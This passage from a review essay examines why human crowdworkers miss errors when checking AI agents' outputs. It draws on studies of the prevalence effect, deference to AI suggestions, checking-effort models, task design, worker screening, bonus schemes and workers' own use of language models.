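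Hidden assumptions should be an even greater problem for crowdworkers than for users. A parent who asks about aquarium passes knows where the family lives, but a worker judging the request does not. Unless the developer supplies that information, a worker who notices the assumption can't tell whether it was wrong. Rules about authority present the same problem, because a worker who has never seen the advertiser's contract has no reason to object to a polite and helpful offer.

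## Attention, expectation and effort

When a worker approves an agent's email that confirms a meeting for the wrong day, there are several possible reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The worker may never have looked at the date, or may have read it without realising that it was wrong. The worker may also have felt a slight doubt and dismissed it because the agent's last twenty emails were fine, or may have noticed the discrepancy and assumed that the agent was right.

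| Why the worker missed the error | What would show it | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | Very little time on the item, or no gaze on the date | Asking the worker to copy out the date |
| Looked but did not recognise it | The worker still passes the email when someone points to the date | Training, or showing the original request |
| Wanted stronger evidence because errors seemed rare | Hits and false alarms both fall, while d′ stays the same | Making errors seem more common |
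| Deferred to the machine | The worker catches the same error when a person appears to have made it | Having the worker find the answer before seeing the agent's |

A single miss can have several of these causes, since a worker who expects no errors will probably also look less carefully. Eye tracking can show whether people never looked at an error or looked at it without recognising it. In a study by Staub and colleagues, students overlooked a doubled "the" a third of the time even when their eyes had landed on both copies. *The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether emails were phishing attempts. Their gaze tended to spread widely and evenly over the message when they detected phishing correctly, and to stay in clusters when they missed it or raised a false alarm. That suggests some people missed the clues because they never looked at them, although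 people who were already suspicious may also have searched more widely.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

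In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among up to 18 pictures of everyday objects. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The columns for false alarms, d′ and c are for the half who could not, and d′ and c are calculated from that group's average rates.

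| Pictures with a tool | Misses, no correction | False alarms | d′ | c | Misses, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Sensitivity stayed the same as tools became rarer, but participants became much more reluctant to report seeing one. The lowest false-alarm rate is based on only about six responses, so the last d′ is approximate.

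This reluctance was partly haste. Participants who had the correction key missed 27% of the rarest tools at first but then corrected most of those misses, so they had often noticed the tool just after answering "no". Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity may not cause high miss rates in slower tasks. Their participants answered in less than three seconds on average, whereas doctors usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

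*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that breast screening experts missed cancers when 1% of the cases were cancerous but found the same cancers when 50% were. Low motivation probably doesn't explain this, because the experts read the 1% batch as part of their real work and the 50% batch in a laboratory. But the two settings also differed in other ways, so the comparison is less well controlled than a laboratory experiment.

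It can be sensible to demand more evidence when errors are rare, as implied by the first section's rule for the best threshold, which amounts to c = ln β/d′. Under this rule, a worker with a d′ of 1.53 who wants only to maximise accuracy should catch about 78% of errors when half the outputs are faulty, but only 25% when a tenth are. A developer who needs to know how often an agent fails would want a lower threshold, but the worker has no reason to adopt one unless the developer asks for it.

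Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to report the rare thing too often. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who failed to detect rare fake IDs, describes an experiment in which people sorting coloured dots began to call purple dots blue when blue ones became rare. Feedback may partly determine which effect occurs. In the ID experiments, participants shifted their threshold when they received feedback on a batch with few examples of one kind. The dot experiment suggests that a worker who seldom sees a rude email might start to flag emails that are merely brisk. A wrong date is less open to reinterpretation.

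### The rare-event labelling experiments

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the prevalence effect in students and then in crowdworkers. Participants classified images of white blood cells as cancerous ("blasts") or not. Three specialists supplied the reference labels. Because each image showed a single cell, participants could hardly miss a blast by failing to look at it.

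The student data came from 96 undergraduates. They practised with feedback, then worked without it, and knew the proportion of blasts before each block of images. In one experiment, 39 students saw blocks with 25%, 50% and 75% blasts. In the other, 57 students saw blocks with 50% blasts and then blocks with either 10% or 90%. In both experiments, misses fell and false alarms rose as blasts became more common. The average student missed 51.1% of the blasts in the 10% blocks, and the average false-alarm rate in the 90% blocks was also above 50%.

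Epping and colleagues then took the majority of seven randomly chosen answers for each image. This reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence the majority missed more blasts than the average student did. When most people miss an error, adding votes makes the group more likely to miss it too.

For the field experiment, the researchers recruited 290 people through DiagnosUs, a platform where workers label medical images in contests. Prizes ranged from $30 for first place to $1 for eighth to twelfth, and everyone else earned nothing. Workers had to judge at least 200 images to be eligible for a prize. They got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, 20% of which showed blasts. On the other third, they saw the correct answer after responding, and their performance on these images determined their rank.

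The researchers tested three remedies for missed blasts:

- They raised the share of blasts among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, without changing the other images.
- They asked some workers for the probability that a cell was a blast, instead of a yes or no.
- They recalibrated the probabilities, using the images with known answers to measure how far workers' estimates were off.

Balanced feedback reduced misses and increased false alarms, which made the two error rates more equal for both individual workers and pooled answers. Asking for probabilities made little difference to individual miss rates, but averaging nine workers' probabilities led to far fewer missed blasts than pooling nine yes-or-no answers.

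Recalibration used the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. The number a makes the estimates more or less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. The researchers fitted both numbers for each worker, averaged the corrected answers of nine workers, and then fitted the formula again to the averages.

| Answers with 20% blasts in the feedback | Misses | False alarms |
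|---|---|---|
| One worker, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One worker, recalibrated | 58% | About 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no answers, pooled | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine probabilities, recalibrated individually and as a group | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each worker's probabilities separately made misses more common, and only correcting the group average reduced them. In one set of averages before this group correction, about three-quarters of the images with an average blast probability between 29% and 43% were blasts, but a 50% cut-off would have classified them all as normal. The workers had evidently noticed something suspicious in these cells but gave probabilities that were too low.

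These results may not carry over to an agent's emails or reports, which take much longer to judge than a cell and may contain an error in a passage the worker never reads. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how expectations affect the checking of text, but its reviewer was a language model, not a person. The model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the instructions stated the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but it tended to check either everything or nothing. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. People may take a stated error rate less literally, but the experiment shows that expecting few errors can stop a reviewer from checking.

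### Adding known errors to the batch

Balanced feedback works by making errors seem common. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls that faced in different directions. Of the 250 displays, 10% contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with almost no false alarms. The improvement was similar whether the added displays came in one group, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the session, with a T in all of them.

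In later experiments students looked for both a T and an O, and improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the added displays. Eye tracking showed that their gaze went more readily to shapes resembling that letter, but they did not inspect more of the display or lower their threshold. If the same holds for text, seeding a batch with wrong dates would help workers find other wrong dates, but not a missing vegan main course.

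Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts where targets were common raised false alarms as well as hits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into a screening session was no better than having each scan read twice. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. More time and more prompting therefore do not reliably counteract the expectation of finding nothing.

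### How people react to an AI's past errors

Workers usually have to guess how often an agent fails, perhaps from the outputs they have already seen. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how seeing a tool's earlier outputs changes people's willingness to use it. The participants were 577 American adults recruited on Prolific who had passed an attention check. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex.

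Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. A random price decided whether they got to use it, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

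A participant who expected the tool to keep its earlier success rate and cared only about average winnings would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. That is a drop of 20 cents, but the actual bids fell by 6. Risk aversion or participants' doubts about the prompts they had to write may explain part of the difference. Still, the weak reaction resembles the result of Biswas and colleagues, whose participants revised their beliefs about an AI only about half as much as they should have.

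The experiment measured reliance rather than error detection, because participants did not have to find faults in the diagrams. It suggests that workers who see an agent fail often will become more wary, but not wary enough. It does not show whether wariness makes them better at catching errors or only briefly more alert, as the programmers may have been after a visible failure.

### Deferring to the machine

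Researchers can isolate deference by keeping the error the same and changing only who seems to have made it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list stating which were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher was told that the suggested mark came from either "a colleague" or "an AI", and then gave their own mark.

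The researchers measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one. When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap averaged 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. The paper's figure of 22% comes from a regression, which estimated the difference at 0.30 points. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

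A teacher who kept the suggested mark would have had a gap of 3 points, so teachers corrected roughly half of a harsh error on average under either label. Most of the remaining gap was there even when the suggestion came from a colleague. Suggested marks therefore influenced the teachers in general, and the AI label added a smaller effect in one direction. The teachers were also professionals with the correct answers in front of them, and crowdworkers seldom have those answers.

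Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much higher acceptance of wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people, recruited through a university laboratory and online. Participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it either answer correctly or confidently give the tempting wrong answer with a short explanation.

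The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they accepted it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, the rate was 73.2%.

These figures overstate the effect of deference, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Without a chatbot, participants answered 45.8% of questions correctly. When a faulty chatbot was available, accuracy was 31.5%, including questions on which people ignored it. If people who ignored it did as well as those who had no chatbot, those who consulted it were right about 19% of the time. On that assumption, the chatbot lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points, and roughly two-thirds of their wrong answers would have been wrong without it. This estimate is rough because people who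 sought help may have been weaker at the questions.

Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit on each question did not make people accept wrong answers noticeably more often, but those who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one themselves. In the third, some Prolific workers earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The experiment combined pay and feedback, so it does not show which of them helped.

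Participants in these experiments solved problems with optional help, whereas a crowdworker checking an agent's answer always sees it and knows it may be wrong. The results apply most directly to workers who see the agent's solution first and then have to solve the problem themselves to check it.

### When a worker paid per item stops checking

Checking takes time, so how thoroughly a worker checks is partly a choice. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model this choice for an employee who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The chance of detecting an error, φ(s), is zero without effort and rises with effort s, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. The cost of checking, C(s), rises faster and faster. The worker keeps checking until another unit of effort would cost more than it is expected to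 gain, and does not check at all if

q · G · φ′(0) ≤ C′(0)

Here q is the AI's error rate and G is what the worker gains by catching an error, minus the effort of redoing the task. The left side is the expected gain from the first moment of checking, and the right side is the effort it takes. A rational worker may therefore check nothing, even if they are unbiased and don't trust the AI too much.

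Crowdworkers don't usually redo the task, and many earn a fixed fee for each item whatever their verdict. Let v be the value of a minute of the worker's time and V the number of minutes spent checking. Let L be the expected loss from passing a faulty output, which is the chance that the developer discovers the miss multiplied by what it then costs the worker. For the chance of finding an error, take the curve that Lijo borrows from search theory, 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. The worker's expected return on an item is then

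fee − vV − qL · e^(−V/κ)

The fee does not depend on V, so a higher fee alone gives this worker no reason to check for longer. The second term is the cost of the time, and the third is the expected loss from errors that slip through. Setting the derivative with respect to V to zero gives the best checking time:

V = κ · ln(qL/(vκ))

This is positive only if qL > vκ, so the worker stops checking once error prevalence q falls to q₀ = vκ/L. Above q₀, the hit rate is 1 − q₀/q.

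Suppose the worker's time is worth 15 cents a minute, errors take five minutes to find on average, and the expected loss from a miss is $7.50. Then q₀ = 10%.

| Error prevalence | Minutes spent checking | Hit rate | Missed errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9 | 75% | 10 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 50% | 10 |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 40% to 10%, the worker misses the same number of errors because they check less. A lower hit rate when errors are rare can therefore mean either that workers have a stricter threshold for flagging errors or that they have stopped looking. The time they spend on each item would help to distinguish the two.

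An expected loss of $7.50 is also unrealistically high for a task that pays a dollar or two. If the developer re-examined one verdict in ten, each discovered miss would have to cost the worker $75 to reach that figure. If the expected loss were 75 cents or less, q₀ would be at least 100%, and a worker who cared only about money would never check. Many workers also care about their approval rating or about doing the job well, and both add to L. The model leaves out false alarms, so it does not cover workers who flag outputs without reading them.

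Workers decide how long to check based on how prevalent they believe errors are, even when that belief is wrong. If the true prevalence is 40% but a worker believes it is 20%, the worker checks for 3.5 minutes instead of 6.9 and misses half of the errors instead of a quarter. Trust in the agent can therefore cause workers to miss errors by making a long check seem pointless, even if they don't defer to the agent on any particular answer.

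### Fatigue over a session

In this model, tiredness raises q₀, the error prevalence at which a worker stops checking, because it makes errors slower to find and each further minute of checking more of an effort. Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, offers only indirect evidence of this effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that participants in those experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An agent's output also stays on the screen, so a tired worker can still reread it.

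Fleck and Mitroff's participants worked at their own pace for about 80 minutes and were offered a break after every 200 pictures. Half of them saw the rarest tools at the end of the session and half at the beginning, and the order had no systematic effect on the results. But with only ten people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of fatigue.

A developer can look for fatigue by putting the outputs in a random order for each worker and spreading seeded errors evenly over the session. If sensitivity (d′) is lower in the last part of the session than in the first, workers are probably tired or reading less carefully. If only the response criterion (c) rises, they have more likely come to expect fewer errors. Workers may also learn what to look for as they tire, which can hide the fatigue, so a steady hit rate does not prove that the session was short enough.

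## Task design, screening and pay

Developers decide what crowdworkers see, who takes part and how much they earn. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices, and most mattered less than how hard the error was to recognise.

### Correcting an error as well as flagging it

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested three design choices at once on 2,784 crowdworkers from Prolific, all living in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, and the worker said whether it was correct. The task presented the figures as AI output, but the researchers had written them by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Experts had supplied the reference labels.

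Each choice had two versions, which made eight groups of about 350 people. The first three tables were meant to create an impression of the AI, so only the last seven counted. The AI's figures were wrong in four of those and right in three.

| Choice | Two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Flag a wrong figure, or flag it and enter the right one | Having to correct led to fewer flags, more misses and fewer false alarms |
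| First three figures | All right, or all wrong | No significant effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No significant effect |

Workers who had to enter the right figure were correct 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. This small gain disappeared in a regression that controlled for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the requirement mainly raised the criterion, so workers wanted more evidence before they flagged a figure but were no better at telling wrong figures from right ones. Beck and colleagues attribute this to effort, since a worker who accepts a doubtful figure doesn't have to find another. Some workers may also have looked for the right figure and found that the AI's was correct, which would explain part of the drop in false alarms.

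The effect could be larger for an agent's work, because correcting it usually takes far more effort than copying a number from a table. A worker who must plan a better trip before rejecting a bad one has a strong reason to accept the bad one. Beck and colleagues recommend having different people find and fix errors, as Soylent did. A compromise would be to ask workers only to point to the error, which takes less effort than correcting it and still shows whether they flagged the output for the right reason.

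The type of error affected workers' accuracy much more than task design, screening or pay did. Workers caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of wrong figures when finding the error meant applying the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was right, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

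A worker who flagged all seven figures would have scored 57%, which also makes the overall accuracy less impressive. Every worker saw an AI's figure, so the experiment cannot show how many errors they would have avoided by looking up the numbers unaided.

### Length, wording and rating scales

Long material seems to cause false alarms as well as misses. In the hotel study by Schmidtová and colleagues, workers given longer descriptions more often marked correct text as wrong, apparently because they could not find the supporting passage. A developer can shorten the task by showing only the relevant extract, but if the agent chooses the extract, the worker sees the evidence the agent relied on and misses any passage it overlooked.

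The wording of the question determines what the worker looks for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a study that found crowdworkers poorly suited to judging whether a text was useful or free of repetition, but suitable for judging other qualities if researchers interpreted the results carefully. The survey does not test wordings, but the finding suggests replacing "Is this a good confirmation email?" with a narrower question such as "Does the date match the one in the request?" However, workers may then ignore errors the question doesn't mention.

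Developers must also choose how workers give their answers. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four rating methods and also collected written and spoken comments. The 20 participants, five per method, were not crowdworkers and did the task in an office under supervision. They judged eight single responses, two from each of four language models, for qualities such as correctness and readability. The researchers used the results to estimate how many people each method would need to detect differences between the responses.

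| Method | Average time per person | People needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Say whether it meets each criterion | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Compare every pair | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

Estimates based on five people per method are very rough, but the differences in time are easy to explain because eight responses make 28 pairs to compare. Some participants found the comparisons so repetitive that they began to skim. GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral last with every method, while the order of the two models between them varied.

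A score does not show whether an output contains an error, though scoring may be the cheapest way to rank models. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, points out that ratings on a scale also don't identify the faulty passage. An average of 3.8 out of 5 could come from many small flaws or a few disastrous failures, and there is no sound way to convert it into a success rate. Rankings don't show whether an output contains an error either, because the most accurate of several summaries can still be wrong. However, *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) found that Mechanical Turk workers were largely reliable when they picked the most and least accurate summaries, whereas the reliability of their ratings depended on the scale and the texts.

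Marking the faulty words gives the developer the most information but is the most demanding task for the worker. To measure an agent's success rate, it may be enough to have workers give a pass or fail verdict and point to one error.

### Side-by-side display and practice

Ratings also depend on what else the worker has seen. For *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers rate story openings of at most 150 words. People had written 200 of them, and the other 200 came from GPT-2, an early language model whose stories soon went off topic. Three people rated each opening from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The workers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%.

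| Raters and display | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, stories shown separately | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, stories shown separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The first row has ranges because the researchers repeated the task with the human stories on three days, with new workers each time. Depending on the day, GPT-2's stories looked either slightly worse than the human ones or about as good. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they rated GPT-2's 0.79 points lower for relevance, compared with at most 0.27 when they saw the stories separately. The teachers' gap was still larger, at 1.28.

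The teachers had rated all the human stories a week before they saw GPT-2's, so they already had a standard in mind. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) removed this advantage by having three other teachers rate randomly mixed human and GPT-2 stories. These teachers also preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where the difference was unclear.

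A developer could apply this by showing workers a correct result beside the agent's, which would make a missing flight or hotel night easier to notice. But the developer would need a correct result for every task, and on the open web many different results may be correct, so workers might flag harmless differences, such as another airline at the same price.

Practice can also give workers a standard. The teachers needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled, whereas most of the crowdworkers rated only one or two. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also fixed more silent defects after they learned how they had done. But none of the three kinds of training that Clark and colleagues tried made workers significantly better at telling human text from machine text (Synced, 2021), perhaps because there was no reliable clue to learn. A worker who practises comparing dates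 in emails with dates in requests at least learns a method that works.

Hiring people who already have the skill may cost little more. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 to have Mechanical Turk workers rate 200 stories, compared with $187.50 for teachers they knew and $262.50 for certified teachers from the freelancing site Upwork.

### What an attention check shows

Attention checks are supposed to be easy. One common type is an instruction, placed in the middle of the task, to ignore the question and choose a particular answer. Workers who fail have probably not read the instruction, so a developer has good reason to doubt the rest of their answers. Passing shows that a worker read the instruction, but it is weak evidence that they would notice an agent's error, such as a booking for the wrong Friday.

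*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) shows that workers can pass an attention check and still judge summaries poorly. The researchers gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a short course in judging summaries, then a test that included an attention check. Workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions each, such as whether everything in the summary was in the article. Sixty-two workers failed the check, and only 26 of the 138 who passed made at most one mistake on the test. Some of the other 112 may have reasonably disagreed with the researchers about which information was important.

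The check was still useful. Without the workers who failed it, average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.25 to 0.41.

Requiring workers to pass many checks excludes some careful people, because they also have lapses. If a careful worker passes each check 90% of the time, a developer who requires passes on all of four checks will reject 34% of careful workers. In the hotel study, only 24% of workers passed both checks, and some of those who failed may have been competent.

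To find out whether workers detect errors, a developer has to test them on seeded errors that resemble the agent's real ones. If the agent's typical mistake is to confirm the right time on the wrong day, the test should contain emails with that mistake, mixed with correct emails to measure false alarms. It also needs enough seeded errors to separate good workers from weak ones. Suppose good workers catch 70% of such errors and weak workers catch 40%. If the test has two seeded errors and workers must catch both, 49% of the good workers pass and 16% of the weak ones. If it has ten and workers must catch at least six, 85% of the good workers pass and 17% of the weak ones.

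### Selecting workers

The usual first filter is the platform's approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that customers accepted. It excludes few people, because customers seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or more. In their experiments, an average of 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four questions. When the researchers required a rate of at least 99% and 10,000 approved tasks, the share was still 35%.

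Speed is a more direct sign of carelessness, but the platform's timer can overstate how long workers spend on each task. Some workers accept many tasks at once and then do them one after another, so the timer runs on all of them at the same time. Mechanical Turk reported that one worker took an average of 360 seconds per story, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds.

Slow workers are not necessarily good ones, however. Zhang, Mille and colleagues removed everyone who had finished faster than a normal reading speed allows or had done fewer than three tasks, but agreement among the remaining workers hardly changed. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether their verdict was right or wrong. Filtering out people who disagree with the majority isn't dependable either. *LC-Score* (2023) excluded the Mechanical Turk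 workers who agreed least with others about how hard texts were to understand, but its results did not become more reliable.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues used a second stage to select workers more strictly. The 26 people who did well on the first test could then rate 40 summaries, which took about an hour, and 12 finished. Finding each of these 12 cost about $43. Eight of them then completed a new task, rating how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

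On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the selected workers' ratings and the experts' was 0.03, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4. The workers' figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so it doesn't show whether they judged well or badly. Selecting them had cost $514, but the second stage tested whether people would finish a long task, not whether their ratings were correct. One of the 12 workers submitted most of those ratings in less time than it takes to read the articles, despite having passed the first test. A developer therefore needs to keep testing workers after hiring them.

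In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) screened mainly by reviewing the submitted work. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a text, such as a summary or a reply in a conversation, agreed with its source. To take part, workers needed only 50 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. They had to write a short explanation for every verdict, and the researchers read every explanation. The researchers rejected 1,163 submissions and approved 1,200, a rejection rate of 49.2%. Some explanations were meaningless or contradicted the verdict, and some workers had pasted the same explanation under several items.

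Even the approved verdicts were poor. Three workers judged each of 400 items, and their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.074, close to chance. By majority vote, they accepted 75.8% of the items, although most of the items were faulty according to the datasets' original labels. At least 37.9% of the items that all three workers passed were faulty. Reading the explanations had removed workers who were obviously not trying, but it could miss those whose explanations were sincere but wrong.

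Workers who judged more items were more accurate. They may have learned from practice, or less able workers may have quit sooner. Most workers judged only a few items, so a developer who lets anyone join for one or two items will get many verdicts from beginners.

Beck and colleagues found that accuracy also varied with workers' attitude to AI, which platforms do not usually record. A week before the main task, 1,230 of their participants answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable attitude missed fewer wrong figures and raised more false alarms, but were more accurate overall. More than half of the AI's figures were wrong, which gave sceptical workers an advantage. If only one output in twenty were faulty, their additional false alarms could easily outweigh the additional errors they caught, so sceptics are not necessarily the best choice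 for every batch.

### Bonuses for hidden tests

In the earlier studies that Beck and colleagues review, higher fixed pay did not consistently improve the quality of work, and bonuses had mixed results. The previous section's model of a worker paid per item predicts the finding on fixed pay, because the worker earns the same fee however long they spend checking.

A bonus for catching seeded errors changes that. Workers cannot tell which errors are seeded, so to earn the bonus they have to check every output. Let s be the share of outputs that contain a seeded error and b the bonus for catching one. In the same model, sb takes the place of qL. With v again the value of a minute of the worker's time and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, the best checking time for a worker who cares only about money is

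V = κ · ln(sb/(vκ))

The hit rate is then 1 − vκ/(sb), and the worker doesn't check unless sb is greater than vκ. With time worth 15 cents a minute and errors that take five minutes to find, sb must exceed 75 cents. If one output in ten has a seeded error, a bonus of $7.50 is just too small to make the worker check, while with a bonus of $15 the worker checks for 3.5 minutes and has a hit rate of 50%. The developer would pay an average bonus of 75 cents per output, for checking time worth 52 cents to the worker. The developer could halve the bonus by doubling the number of seeded errors, but every seeded output takes up time that the worker could have spent on the agent's real work.

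By this standard, the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment was tiny. The top tenth of workers each received £0.75, which is 7.5 pence per worker on average for ten tables. The bonus gave people who did not expect to reach the top tenth no reason to try harder. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about larger bonuses that any worker can earn.

A bonus that rewards only hits has an obvious flaw, which is that a worker can collect it by flagging everything. Suppose a worker thinks an output is faulty with probability p, and loses g for flagging a sound test item. Flagging pays if pb > (1 − p)g, or

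p > g/(b + g)

If there is no penalty for false alarms, g is zero and workers earn the most on average by flagging at the slightest doubt. If g equals b, they earn the most by flagging only when an error is more likely than not. The developer can set the workers' threshold for flagging by choosing g and b.

The table compares three bonuses for a batch with ten faulty and ten sound test items. The careful worker has a hit rate H of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate F of 0.1.

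| Bonus | Careful worker | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents for each error caught | $3.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 25 cents for each correct verdict | $3.75 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| $5 × (H − F) | $2.50 | $0 | $0 |

Only the last bonus pays nothing to people who don't read. It also pays nothing, on average, to those who flag at random, because their hit rate and false-alarm rate are equal.

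A developer can pay workers in proportion to their test results or pay a fixed sum to everyone above a pass mark. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these schemes mathematically for people who choose the better of two model responses. Because tests measure effort imperfectly, either scheme leaves the developer worse off than if it could observe effort directly. With n test items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay, but only to 1/√(n log n) with a pass mark. Going from 10 to 40 test items would cut the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay and about two-fifths with a pass mark. Intuitively, a pass mark mainly motivates people near it, since those certain to pass or fail gain nothing by working harder.

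The same paper proposes judging annotators by whether they are consistent with themselves, which makes sense for preferences, where there may be no right answer. This method would not work for error detection, because a worker who marks every output as correct is perfectly consistent but catches no errors.

Pay also cannot give workers knowledge they lack. The experts in *DeepFact* knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests, but they still accepted many false claims.

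### Workers who let AI do the checking

A worker can also earn a bonus by pasting the agent's email into a chatbot and submitting the chatbot's verdict. The developer has then paid for a person's judgment but received an LLM's, possibly from the same model that the agent runs on. The LLM's verdict may be more accurate than the worker's own, but it is not an independent human check.

In the first well-known estimate, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West concluded that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers summarising scientific abstracts had used a language model. This task is tedious for people and easy for a model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* repeated the task a few weeks later with 161 Prolific workers and estimated 33% to 35%. These figures cover one type of task in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and they do not show how many workers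 use AI to judge outputs today.

A second experiment, with 720 workers, tested ways to discourage AI use. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A polite request to summarise the abstract in their own words had no significant effect. Only 11 of 31 workers with clear signs of AI use admitted it, so self-reports were unreliable. Preventing copying can also make the remaining AI use harder to detect, because pasted text is one of the best clues. Showing text as an image is also less of an obstacle now that chatbots can read images.

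*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that a language model seemed to have produced. The most common clues were a style typical of AI and very fast completion, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Thirteen took no action. The survey doesn't measure how many workers used AI, and some of the other 56 researchers may have missed it. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

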